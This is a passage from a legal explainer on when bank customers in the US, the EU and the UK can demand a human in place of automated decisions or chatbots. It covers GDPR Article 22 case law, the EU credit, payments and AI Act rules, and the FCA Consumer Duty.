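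The California rules cover financial institutions' lending tools only where the data falls outside those exemptions, although another article in the National Law Review describes them as imposing new requirements on such tools. They might cover a sole trader seeking a business loan, because the federal privacy law protects only people who obtain financial products for personal, family or household purposes. Colorado's law has no such exemption. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) predicts that Colorado's rules will have a wider influence on AI policy, partly because they cover data that California leaves out.

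### Federal bills and challenges to state laws

In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he criticised Colorado's 2024 law for its ban on algorithmic discrimination. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Congress does not appear to have passed a law that does.

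Colorado's replacement law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, so federal officials have less to object to. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (May 2026) warned that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's AI company xAI could still delay the law, but in late November Zweifel-Keegan was giving its start date as 1 January.

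National banks may have a separate argument against Colorado's law. Federal law overrides a state consumer finance law that "prevents or significantly interferes with" a national bank's exercise of its powers, and a bank could claim that mandatory human review interferes with its power to lend. No court appears to have ruled on this argument.

The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a federal bill, would give customers more direct access to people. Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced it in July 2025, mainly to discourage companies from moving call centre jobs abroad. The House version would require a company using AI for customer service to disclose this and offer a transfer to a human in the United States, according to Congress.wiki's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*. Financial Services Perspectives, a law firm's blog, lists banks, credit unions and mortgage servicers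 among the businesses the bill would affect.

The bill would help the man with the frozen account reach someone, but would not require that person to be able to lift the freeze. In September 2026, PolicyRisk's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* still listed the House version as introduced, the first stage of the process. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

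## When does GDPR Article 22 entitle someone to a human decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR lets people ask for a human when a firm makes a decision about them without meaningful human involvement and that decision has legal or similarly significant effects. They can explain their side, contest the result and have someone at the firm review the case. The woman whose bank refused her loan within seconds would have this right in the EU, unless an underwriter had genuinely weighed her application. Article 22 does not give customers a general right to talk to someone at their bank.

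### What counts as a decision?

The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. The Court of Justice of the EU set out three conditions that must all be met for Article 22 to apply: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on the person or affects them "similarly significantly".

The GDPR does not define "decision". Recital 71, part of the preamble that helps courts interpret the binding articles, says a decision "may include a measure" and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to cover the calculation of a credit score.

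That breadth helps the man whose bank froze his account on a Friday evening. Even if the bank doesn't consider the freeze a decision about him, it can easily be described as a measure. Fraud monitoring also evaluates a customer's behaviour, which the GDPR treats as profiling. If no employee was involved in the freeze, his main difficulty will probably be the exceptions to Article 22.

A legal effect is a change to someone's rights, such as the cancellation of a contract. Whether an effect is "similarly significant" depends on the circumstances, and even a small sum can lead to a dispute. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The dispute was about what explanation she was owed, and the Court assumed that Article 22 applied. An account freeze that stops someone paying the rent would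 probably count as significant.

### When does a human's involvement count?

A bank cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "confirm". Under joint guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, a decision is still solely automated if an employee routinely applies the system's output without any real influence on the result. The employee's involvement is meaningful only if they have the authority and competence to change the decision and consider all the relevant data.

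Suppose an underwriter sees a red or green light for each applicant and needs a manager's permission to override it. The underwriter's involvement looks like a token gesture, even though a person submits the final decision. An underwriter who reads the bank statements, can phone the applicant and sometimes approves people with low scores is making a decision, using the score as one piece of evidence. Many lenders will fall between these two examples, and the guidelines set no minimum time per file or minimum rate of disagreement with the system.

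The guidelines do not bind courts, but courts have asked similar questions. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not satisfied that their part in the decisions was much more than symbolic. The case was about work, but a bank that freezes accounts and has a remote team approve the alerts could face the same argument.

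The GDPR makes the firm that decides why and how to use the data (the "controller") responsible for showing that it complies, so the bank would need evidence. Records of what reviewers saw and how often they changed the outcome would help.

### SCHUFA and the score as the decision

SCHUFA's scores estimate how likely people are to repay by grouping them with others who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman the Court called OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

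OQ complained to the data protection authority of the German state of Hesse in October 2018. The authority rejected her complaint in 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

The Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the applicant had a poor score, so the score played a determining role and significantly affected the applicant.

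The Court also worried that firms could escape Article 22 by having one firm calculate the score and another decide on the loan. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency that knew how the score worked would owe OQ no explanation of it. The lender might owe her one, but would generally lack the information to give it.

The case note *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen* notes that a bank employee made the final decision to refuse the loan. So the earlier score can still fall under Article 22 even when a human makes the final decision. Lenders that had relied on a final human sign-off lost some of that protection, as did agencies that had relied on their clients having one.

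It is uncertain how far this extends. The Court did not say what share of refusals shows that a lender draws strongly on an agency's score. A lender that also considers income, spending and an interview might not meet that test. The Court also did not decide what happens when a bank calculates its own score and passes it to its own underwriter. That case leaves less of a gap in protection, because the same firm holds the score and makes the final decision, and the more natural question is whether the underwriter's involvement is meaningful.

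Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that, after SCHUFA, the duties under Article 22 fall on the credit agency as well as the lender. An applicant may therefore have to persuade someone at the agency to correct the score and someone at the bank to grant the loan, because the agency cannot lend and the bank may not know how the agency reached the score.

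### A prohibition or a right to invoke?

Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject to" solely automated decisions. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this barred firms from making such decisions without a valid exception, or only required them to stop when someone objected.

The second reading fits Article 22's use of the word "right" and its place in the GDPR's chapter on individual rights, beside others that people have to exercise, such as the right to see their data. It would also have suited lenders, because most applicants do not know that Article 22 exists. A lender could have automated nearly every refusal and had staff handle the few objections.

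The data protection authorities' guidelines treated Article 22 as a prohibition. In SCHUFA the Court agreed, calling it "a prohibition in principle" that applies whether or not the individual invokes it. A regulator can therefore act against a lender even if no customer has objected. The exception for explicit consent also supports this reading, because a firm would have little reason to obtain consent if it could make automated decisions whenever the person did not object.

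Where an exception to the prohibition applies, however, the firm can automate the decision, and the customer then has to ask for human involvement. The Court's ruling settled whether the firm needs a justification for automating, but did not remove the customer's need to ask.

### The three exceptions

The first exception covers decisions that are "necessary" for entering into or performing a contract with the person. Lenders are its obvious users, but they can disagree with regulators about what is necessary. Under the guidelines, automation can be necessary when the volume of data makes routine human involvement impractical, but a firm should consider less intrusive ways of reaching the same goal. By that standard, an app that handles thousands of small, instant loans a day has a better argument than a bank that takes three weeks over each mortgage. On a stricter view, automation is never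 necessary, because a human can assess a loan application.

The second exception applies when EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. Recital 71 gives fraud monitoring as an example, so the bank that froze the man's account would probably look to this exception first. It would need a law that authorises automated decisions, and a general duty to monitor fraud may not be enough.

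In SCHUFA, the only possible exception to the prohibition was a provision of German law on scoring. The Wiesbaden court doubted that the provision was valid, partly because it regulated the use of scores but not their creation. If it was invalid, SCHUFA would have been breaking the prohibition. The Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* notes that the national court also had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in the decision to refuse OQ a loan.

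Explicit consent is the third exception. It must be freely given, which is doubtful if a lender offers no other way to apply. The consent is more likely to be valid if applicants can choose between an instant automated decision and a slower human one.

Firms face a further limit if they use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. They can base an automated decision on it only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and they must have suitable safeguards.

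### What must the human do?

When a firm relies on contract or consent, it must give the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must provide the safeguards. The Court said in SCHUFA that those safeguards must include the same three rights, although Article 22 does not list them for decisions authorised by law.

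Under the guidelines, the right to human intervention requires a reviewer who has the authority and ability to change the decision and who assesses all the relevant data, including anything new that the customer supplies. The helpline worker who could only confirm the woman's refusal does not meet that standard. Someone at the bank would have to look at her proof that she had cleared the old debt.

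A loan applicant who gets a human review has no right to a loan as a result. She also has no clear right to a conversation, because she can express her point of view in writing.

The GDPR normally gives firms a month to tell someone what they have done about such a request, with two more months for complex cases. It also requires them to act without undue delay, which should mean much less than a month for a frozen account. But the fixed deadline comes too late to help the man whose rent is due on Monday.

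EU and national legislators can also restrict these rights for purposes listed in the GDPR, such as preventing and investigating crime. A restriction must be necessary and proportionate and must respect the essence of people's rights. A bank could rely on such a restriction to withhold what it knows about a suspected fraud, but only if a law provides for it.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria and the right to an explanation

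A customer who does not know why a system refused her can do little more than tell the reviewer that she disagrees. The GDPR therefore requires firms that make solely automated decisions to give customers "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court decided how much firms must explain.

The customer, whom the Court called CK, complained to the Austrian data protection authority after the phone operator turned her down. The authority ordered the credit assessment firm, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, to explain its assessment of her. The firm challenged the order on trade secrecy grounds and lost in October 2019, but still gave her no further information. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the firm had already done enough, so CK went back to court.

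The firm had said that it gave certain social and demographic data about CK "equal weighting", and the information it supplied suggested that her credit standing was very good. But the assessment it sent to the phone operator had the opposite result. A court-appointed expert thought CK should get the mathematical formula, the value the firm had assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check the explanation against them.

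The Court of Justice required less than that. It held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form that was concise and easy to understand. A complex formula or a description of every step would not satisfy this, because most people could not use either. A firm also cannot avoid this duty by arguing that its system is too complex to explain. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data about them would have changed the result.

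That kind of explanation would be ideal for the woman with the cleared debt. If the bank told her she would have passed had the debt been marked as paid, she would know which document to send. A list of twenty factors that included "payment history" would help her much less.

A firm that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer sees. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret.

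The Court linked this to the right to a human, saying that the main purpose of the explanation is to let people state their view and contest the decision effectively. An unexplained refusal is therefore a problem even at a firm that offers a review, because the customer cannot make good use of the review.

### How authorities have enforced it in finance

A case in Berlin shows how the two duties work together. In May 2023 the city's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 over a credit card application. The bank's online form had asked about the applicant's income, job and personal details, and an algorithm had refused him without specific reasons. He had a high regular income and a good SCHUFA score, so he asked why, but the bank gave him only general information about its scoring. The authority found that he could not tell whether the decision was based on a mistake and so could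 not contest it properly. The bank accepted the fine.

In 2025 the Hamburg authority fined a financial company €492,000 in similar circumstances. The company's systems had rejected credit card applications from people with good credit, and it had not adequately explained the rejections when customers asked.

Both authorities imposed fines for poor explanations, but neither case tested how much a reviewer has to do. The line between a real review and a token one is still clearer in guidance than in decisions about banks. The fines do show that a regulator can act on one customer's complaint about a credit card. The maximum fine for breaching these rights is €20 million or 4% of a firm's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

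Consumers can also complain to a data protection authority for free. If it rejects the complaint, a court can review that decision in full, as the Court of Justice of the EU confirmed in SCHUFA. They can also sue the firm directly and claim compensation if a breach has harmed them. These rights are stronger than those of a US bank customer under Section 1034(c), but using them can be very slow. OQ waited more than five years from her complaint to the Court's ruling, which did not end her case. CK had a final judgment in 2019 and was still trying to have it enforced in 2025.

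### What would the Digital Omnibus change?

The European Commission proposed amending Article 22 on 19 November 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus package to simplify EU digital law. The new text would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of circumstances in which firms may make them, turning the three existing exceptions into permissions. The proposal would also let firms use the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision, which would remove the strongest argument against automated lending.

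The right to human intervention would remain, so the woman could still ask someone at the bank to look at her proof. The proposal would mainly make it easier for the bank to justify fully automating the first decision. More applicants might then depend on a review that they have to know about and request.

Some industry groups welcomed the proposal, saying it would clarify Article 22 and prevent over-broad readings. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, argued that loosening the necessity test would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards. In a later paper, EDRi (2026) also objected to the move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The wording matters because the Court based its reading in SCHUFA partly on the current text. However, a rule that permits automated decisions "only" in three cases still forbids them in all others.

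The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, took a middle position. Its first compromise draft, in February 2026, appeared to drop the change to the structure of Article 22, which EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In April, the member state chairing the talks explained the second draft in the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). This draft kept the prohibition with limited exemptions, but a recital would clarify that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if automation is not the only way to take it.

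That would give lenders much of what the Commission had offered them on the contract exception. It would have less legal force in a recital than in the article itself, but a court deciding what "necessary" means would probably take it seriously.

Business groups complained that the Council was giving up too much of the wider reform. The Confederation of Swedish Enterprise's *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* called it a step in entirely the wrong direction. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) warned instead that the authorities that had read the GDPR broadly would read any new exemptions narrowly. Both objections were to the package as a whole rather than to Article 22 specifically.

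After several more drafts, EU ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October 2026. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the European Parliament had not yet adopted its position and that its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Negotiations can start only once Parliament adopts a position. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) records that EU leaders had asked in March for a deal before the end of the year, which no longer looks achievable. The current Article 22 applies until the two institutions agree a text and it takes effect, but the UK has already rewritten its version.

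### What Article 22 leaves out

Most conversations with a bank's chatbot fall outside Article 22 because they involve no decision about the customer. If a customer asks about a fee and repeatedly gets a useless answer, the bank has not made a decision that significantly affects them, so Article 22 does not entitle them to speak to a person, even if they lose money.

Article 22 is more likely to cover an AI agent, because an agent can act on what the customer tells it. If an agent rejects a customer's claim for €2,000 stolen from their account, and no employee reviews the claim, the customer has a good argument that this is a significant automated decision. The bank might reply that the agent assessed a transaction, not the customer, since recital 71 refers to decisions "evaluating personal aspects" of someone. The outcome could depend on whether the agent took account of the customer's past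 behaviour.

The other large gap is decisions in which a human played a real part. If a loan officer reads the woman's file, overlooks the proof that she paid her debt and refuses her, she has no right under Article 22 to a second opinion. She can still see her data and have errors corrected, but the bank does not have to reconsider the loan. An applicant refused by a machine can therefore have a stronger claim to human review than one refused by a careless human. Some newer EU rules for financial services begin to fill these gaps.

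## Which newer EU rules let consumers ask for a person?

In 2026 two EU directives began giving consumers the right to reach a person in situations that Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover. One applies to people buying a financial service through a chatbot or similar tool. The other applies when a lender uses automated processing to assess an application for consumer credit, even if an employee makes the final decision. A payments law that the EU has almost finished adopting will require human support for customers with a lost, misused or blocked card. The AI Act requires people to oversee credit-scoring systems, but those overseers don't have to deal with customers.

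| Rule | When it applies | What the person must do | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 2023/2673, Article 16d | Before a consumer buys a financial service through an online tool, and afterwards in "justified cases" | Explain the contract | 19 June 2026 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | When a lender uses automated processing to assess a credit application | Explain the assessment, hear the applicant and review the decision | 20 November 2026 |
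| Payment Services Regulation, Article 53 | When a customer reports a lost, stolen or misused card, or asks the bank to unblock one | Help with the report or request | Probably late 2028 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 86 | When a lender uses AI for credit scoring | Oversee the system | 2 December 2027 |

A directive binds banks only through national law. Each member state must pass a law with the required content, a step called transposition, and consumers then rely on that law.

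### Buying through a chatbot

The *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council amending Directive 2011/83/EU* (2023), or Directive 2023/2673, covers financial services that consumers buy at a distance, usually online or by phone. It adds a chapter on these contracts to the EU's general law on consumer rights. If a firm uses "online tools", Article 16d lets a consumer request and obtain human intervention before signing a contract. After signing, the consumer has this right only "in justified cases". The person must use the same language as the information the firm provided before the sale.

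The preamble, which carries less weight than the article itself, gives chatbots, robo-advice (software that recommends financial products) and interactive tools as examples. Before the sale, the consumer should always be able to reach a person free of charge during the firm's business hours. After the sale, a request might be justified if the consumer is renewing a contract, has run into major difficulties or needs the terms explained again, provided this does not place an undue burden on the firm.

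The GDPR also uses the phrase "human intervention", but under Article 16d the person has a different role, which is to explain the product. The article covers "adequate explanations", which should help consumers judge whether a product suits their needs and finances. The person must be able to explain the main features of the contract and how it could affect the consumer, including what happens after a missed payment. Simply repeating the written information might not be enough. But nothing in Article 16d requires the person to have the authority to accept an application, change the terms or reverse a decision.

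The firm also has to prove that it met the explanation requirements. If a customer complained that they had asked a chatbot for a person before buying, the firm would need records showing how it responded.

### Which products does the chatbot rule cover?

Article 16d covers fewer products than its wording suggests, because if another EU law on a particular financial service has its own rules on explanations, only those rules apply, however detailed or brief. The European Parliament and Council named the laws on mortgages, investments and insurance as examples. Consumer credit law also has such rules.

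This probably excludes the woman applying for a personal loan through her bank's app. If the bank's chatbot gave her a confusing answer about the interest rate, she would have to rely on consumer credit law for a better explanation. She would have a weak case for treating the right to a person as separate from the rules on explanations, it seems, because both are in the same article. Article 16d is more likely to help someone opening a current or savings account online, or taking out a loan that consumer credit law does not cover.

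In consumer credit, the guarantee of human intervention concerns the assessment of whether the applicant can repay. Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series* gives a broader impression, presenting the distance-selling and consumer credit laws together as guaranteeing human intervention for people dealing with systems such as chatbots. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes the consumer credit guarantee more precisely, as a similar right for automated creditworthiness assessments.

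The man with the frozen account has a better argument, because being unable to pay the rent is plainly a major difficulty. But the directive covers only contracts made at a distance, so it would not cover him if he opened his account at a branch, even if that branch has since closed and he now has to bank online. It is also unclear whether a rule that took effect in June 2026 applies to an account opened years earlier. Even if the right did apply, the bank could satisfy it by providing someone who could explain the terms on account freezes but not lift the freeze.

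### Ireland's regulations

Member states had to adopt their national laws by 19 December 2025 and apply them from 19 June 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2673* (2023). Ireland missed both dates. On 19 June, the law firm Arthur Cox (2026) reported that the government had not yet published its measures.

Ireland's finance minister, Simon Harris, signed the new rules on 3 July. They add a new Part 5A to the Consumer Rights Act 2022, according to *New rights for financial services consumers introduced* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. The summary describes the main change as a right to speak to a human instead of an AI chatbot, both when buying a financial product and in certain cases afterwards.

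The firm says the right covers purchases by phone as well as online. That could matter as banks introduce AI voice agents, because an automated voice on an ordinary phone line is not obviously an "online tool". The directive's preamble also covers "similar means", which supports the wider reading, but a bank could contest that reading.

Arthur Cox notes that Ireland's Department of Finance decided in 2025 to keep to the directive's minimum requirements on language, pre-contract information and manipulative website design. The directive requires governments to tackle at least one of three design practices, such as making a service harder to leave than to join. Hiding the option to reach a person is not one of the three, but a bank that did so might still break the general ban on interfaces that deceive or manipulate consumers when they sign up.

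In Ireland, a firm that breaks that ban commits an offence punishable by a fine or imprisonment. The Competition and Consumer Protection Commission or, where relevant, the Central Bank of Ireland prosecutes these offences. Mason Hayes & Curran advises businesses to give chatbot users a clear route to a live representative and to train staff to handle those users' requests.

### Refused credit

The woman's refusal is a matter for the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), usually called the Consumer Credit Directive. Its Article 18 requires lenders to assess whether an applicant is likely to repay. If that assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the applicant can obtain human intervention from the lender. She has the right to:

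- a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision;
- put her own point of view to the lender;
- have the lender review both the assessment and the decision on the credit.

The word "involves" makes this right broader than the one in Article 22, which covers only solely automated decisions. If a loan officer refused the woman after weighing her score with the rest of her file, she could still ask for a review under Article 18 because the lender used a score. She would have no such right if an officer assessed her file entirely by hand, but few large lenders work that way.

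The lender owes the applicant an explanation even if it bought the score from a credit agency. She only has to ask the lender, but the lender can explain only what it knows. Lenders will probably need contracts that require agencies to supply enough detail about each score. Otherwise a reviewer might know that the score was low but not that a debt she had already paid caused it.

Lenders must also tell applicants about this right. When they refuse an application, they must inform the applicant without delay and disclose any use of automated processing.

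The reviewer can correct the information behind the woman's credit assessment. If the corrected file shows that she can afford the repayments, the reviewer has a reason to reach a different result, though the lender can still decide not to lend. In general, a lender may grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay, so a reviewer cannot approve an application out of sympathy.

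Article 18 does not specify how independent the reviewer must be. Unlike US mortgage rules for some appeals, it does not require someone who took no part in the first decision. It also sets no deadline for the review and does not require a phone call or a meeting, so a written exchange could be enough. A staff member with no power to change the refusal would struggle to "review" it in any meaningful sense, but courts have not yet had time to rule on what the word requires.

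The new rules cover instalment loans, small loans and "buy now, pay later" schemes, according to *Neues Kreditrecht ab 20. November 2026* from the German consumer centre Verbraucherzentrale NRW. Some of these loans are tiny, and lenders may decide on them in seconds at an online checkout. Human review could cost a lender more than it would earn from the loan, but Article 18 has no exception like Colorado's for reviews that are not commercially reasonable.

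The directive does not cover mortgages. The EU's separate mortgage law requires lenders to tell applicants when a refusal was based on automated processing, but does not give them an equivalent right to a review. Someone refused a €5,000 car loan may therefore have a stronger claim to human review than someone refused a mortgage.

### Which countries have transposed the credit rules?

Member states had until 20 November 2025 to pass their laws on consumer credit, a year before lenders had to follow them. Some were late, and in October 2026 the European Commission gave Spain two more months to bring its rules into line, according to Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar la normativa de créditos* (2026). If a country still doesn't act after such a warning, the Commission can take it to the Court of Justice.

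A delay matters to consumers because they generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company. If the woman lived in a country that had not transposed Article 18, she could not simply cite it to demand a review from her bank. A national court would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and she might be able to claim compensation from the state for failing to transpose it, but neither would get her a quick loan decision. Article 22 would be more useful in the meantime because it binds the bank without any national law.

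Germany's consumer centres were already telling borrowers that the new rights were current law. National laws can differ where the directive leaves details open, so a borrower needs to check the local rules on how to request a review.

### Lost cards and blocked payments

The Payment Services Regulation will replace much of the EU's current law on payments. The European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, which announced the agreement in November 2025, stated that users "must have access to human customer support (not only chatbots)". The agreed text is much narrower than this statement, which sounds like a right to talk to someone about any payment problem.

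Under Article 53 of the text published by the European Parliament (2026), a firm that issues a payment instrument must provide human support for customers who want to report it lost, stolen or misused by a third party, or to have it unblocked. The support must be free, available at least during business hours, and in an official language of the country where the firm provides the service. Customers must also be able to make the report or request at any hour, but outside business hours this can be automated.

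Current EU law already requires a channel for these reports and requests but does not require a human, so Article 53 is a useful but modest change. It will not give customers a right to human support when they want to discuss a fee, a delayed transfer or a mistake in a payment they made themselves.

The man with the frozen account might benefit, depending on what the bank blocked. A "payment instrument" can be a card or an agreed procedure for making payments, which probably includes the login he uses to pay through the app. If the bank blocked his card or login because it suspected fraud, he could ask for a person to help with his request to unblock it. If it froze the whole account under a money-laundering law, the bank could argue that Article 53 does not apply.

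Article 51 of the same text requires the bank to give its specific reasons for the block, beforehand where possible and otherwise immediately afterwards, unless another law forbids it. The bank must then assess within two business days whether those reasons still apply, and lift the block or replace the instrument once they no longer do.

If the bank imposes the block on a Friday evening, two business days could run until Tuesday. If its support staff don't work weekends, the man could also have to wait until Monday, when his rent is due, to speak to anyone. The text also doesn't require a person to carry out the assessment, and it doesn't give the support worker the power to lift the block. The worker might just take down his explanation and pass it to a fraud system that checks the payment again.

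Customers disputing an unauthorised payment will gain a clearer right to be heard. Before a bank concludes that a customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence, it must invite them to describe what happened and take their answer into account. If it suspects fraud or gross negligence, it has 15 business days to refund the money or justify its refusal. It must also name the bodies the customer can take the dispute to. Parliament's negotiators insisted that payment firms take part in out-of-court dispute resolution whenever a consumer chooses it, which would also let someone outside the bank decide the dispute. A bank could still use software to read the customer's description and draft the refusal.

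### When will the payments rules apply?

The Payment Services Regulation is not yet law. Parliament's economic affairs committee approved the agreement on 5 May 2026 by 50 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions (Agence Europe, *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026). The Council of the EU adopted its position unanimously on 29 October, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). The full Parliament still has to vote on that text. The committee's chair said in May that she would recommend accepting it without changes, so rejection or major amendments look unlikely. Lawyers may still renumber the articles before publication.

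The regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, according to PwC Legal's *The PSR and PSD3 move forward* (2026). In April, Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026) put that date in the first half of 2028, assuming the institutions would formally adopt the law in spring 2026. They did not, so the human support requirement is now unlikely to apply before autumn 2028. Because the law is a regulation, governments will not be able to weaken it or add stricter rules of their own.

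### National customer service laws

Member states are still responsible for regulating much of everyday customer service. Directive 2023/2673 generally stops them from adding their own rules on matters it covers, but they can legislate on the rest.

Spain passed a general customer service law, Law 10/2025, in December 2025 and gave companies a year to adapt. It bars companies from relying only on automated systems and lets a caller ask for a person. Unlike Article 16d, it applies whether or not the customer is about to sign a contract. It covers financial services, but appears to apply to banks only where separate financial rules do not already cover the same issue. For a Spanish customer with a frozen account, it could be a more direct way to reach a person than any of the EU rules now in force, though it would not oblige the bank to release the money.

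### Oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, treats AI systems as high-risk if they assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores. It makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, so the high-risk rules probably wouldn't apply to the system that froze the man's account.

Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers should understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for signs that it is going wrong, and guard against trusting it too readily. They should also be able to disregard or override its output and stop the system. Article 26 requires a lender using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

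None of this gives a customer a way to reach them. A lender might employ specialists who track refusal rates, test samples of decisions and switch the model off if it rejects too many reliable borrowers. They could do that job well without ever opening the woman's file. If they found that the model was misreading cleared debts, they could fix it for future applicants, but Article 14 would not oblige the lender to reopen her case. To get her case reopened, she would need the review right in the Consumer Credit Directive.

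Oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act could make a human review of a loan refusal more useful, because staff who can interpret the system's output are better able to explain the decision and spot any error behind it. But Article 14 protects borrowers as a group, and a lender can comply with it while leaving every individual complaint to a chatbot.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people the right to ask a lender to explain a decision based on the output of a high-risk AI system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The lender must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it does not have to reconsider the decision, and it could have software write the explanation.

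The right also applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so the woman would normally get her explanation under the Consumer Credit Directive. Article 86 could matter more to a mortgage applicant refused by an officer who relied partly on an AI score, because the credit directive excludes mortgages and the officer's involvement may rule out Article 22.

An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, as a July 2026 article in the National Law Review explains. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those rules, so a customer might argue that it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and lenders will reply that nobody can rely on it until the postponed rules take effect.

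According to Inside Privacy, the Act's disclosure rule applies earlier, from August 2026, and requires that people be told when they are interacting with AI, unless it is obvious. A bank's customers should therefore know when they are talking to a machine by voice or chat, but the Act does not oblige the bank to offer them a human instead.

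## Does the FCA Consumer Duty allow support by AI alone?

The Consumer Duty does not require firms to offer human support, so a firm can support its customers with AI alone if that meets their needs. This would be hard for a bank that serves the general public, because some of its customers will be bereaved, disabled or locked out of their accounts. The FCA thinks even digital-only firms will probably need staff for some problems of this kind. The UK's complaint rules also do not guarantee the customer a person until a dispute reaches the Financial Ombudsman Service.

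### Principle 12 and the rules beneath it

The Duty came into force on 31 July 2023. Its basis is Principle 12, which requires a firm to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The FCA's *PRIN 2A The Consumer Duty*, a chapter of its Handbook, expands on this principle with three "cross-cutting" rules. A firm must act in good faith towards its customers, avoid causing them foreseeable harm, and enable and support them to pursue their financial objectives. Four groups of more detailed rules, which the FCA calls outcomes, cover products and services, price and value, consumer understanding, and consumer support.

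The detailed rules help define the cross-cutting rules, but the cross-cutting rules can require more. A bank therefore can't justify AI-only support just because the consumer support rules never mention a human. If it knew that customers were losing money because they couldn't reach a human, it could still be causing foreseeable harm.

The good faith rule could also restrict some uses of automation. One of the FCA's examples of bad faith is doing the same activity better or faster when it benefits the firm than when it doesn't, without an objective reason. A lender that let new borrowers talk to staff but gave borrowers in arrears only a chatbot would have to justify the difference.

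The FCA interprets all these rules by asking what a prudent firm in the same business would do, given its customers' needs. If most banks keep a staffed fraud line, a bank without one will find it harder to argue that it was prudent. That standard could loosen if AI gets better at handling fraud reports and other banks close their staffed lines.

### What must customer support achieve?

The consumer support rules in the FCA's *PRIN 2A.6 Consumer Duty* require a firm's support to meet customers' needs and let them use the product as they would reasonably expect. Support must include "appropriate friction", such as a warning before a risky payment, but must not put unreasonable barriers in front of customers who want to ask a question, make a claim, complain, switch or leave. The same standard applies on every channel, and a firm that hires another company to run its chatbot remains responsible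 for the result.

A barrier is unreasonable if it is likely to make customers take unreasonable extra steps, for example because a process is too slow, complex or confusing. A chatbot that never recognises the customer's request could easily be such a barrier, but so could a human. In its guidance, the FCA criticises a firm that makes customers phone to leave and then spends a long time trying to change their minds.

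The man with the frozen account can point to several of these rules, since he can't use his account, get an answer or make a complaint. The woman whose bank refused her a loan has a weaker case. The Duty protects her as a prospective customer, but the FCA's main suggestion for people whom a firm turns down is that the firm consider giving them useful information, such as where to find independent help. To have someone reconsider her application, she would need to rely on UK data law.

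The Duty may help her more against the company that reported her old debt. The FCA's *FG22/5 Final non-Handbook Guidance for firms on the Consumer Duty* gives an example of good practice in which a lender makes sure the public register shows when customers have paid off court judgments, so that other lenders do not reject them because of inaccurate records.

### When is digital-only service enough?

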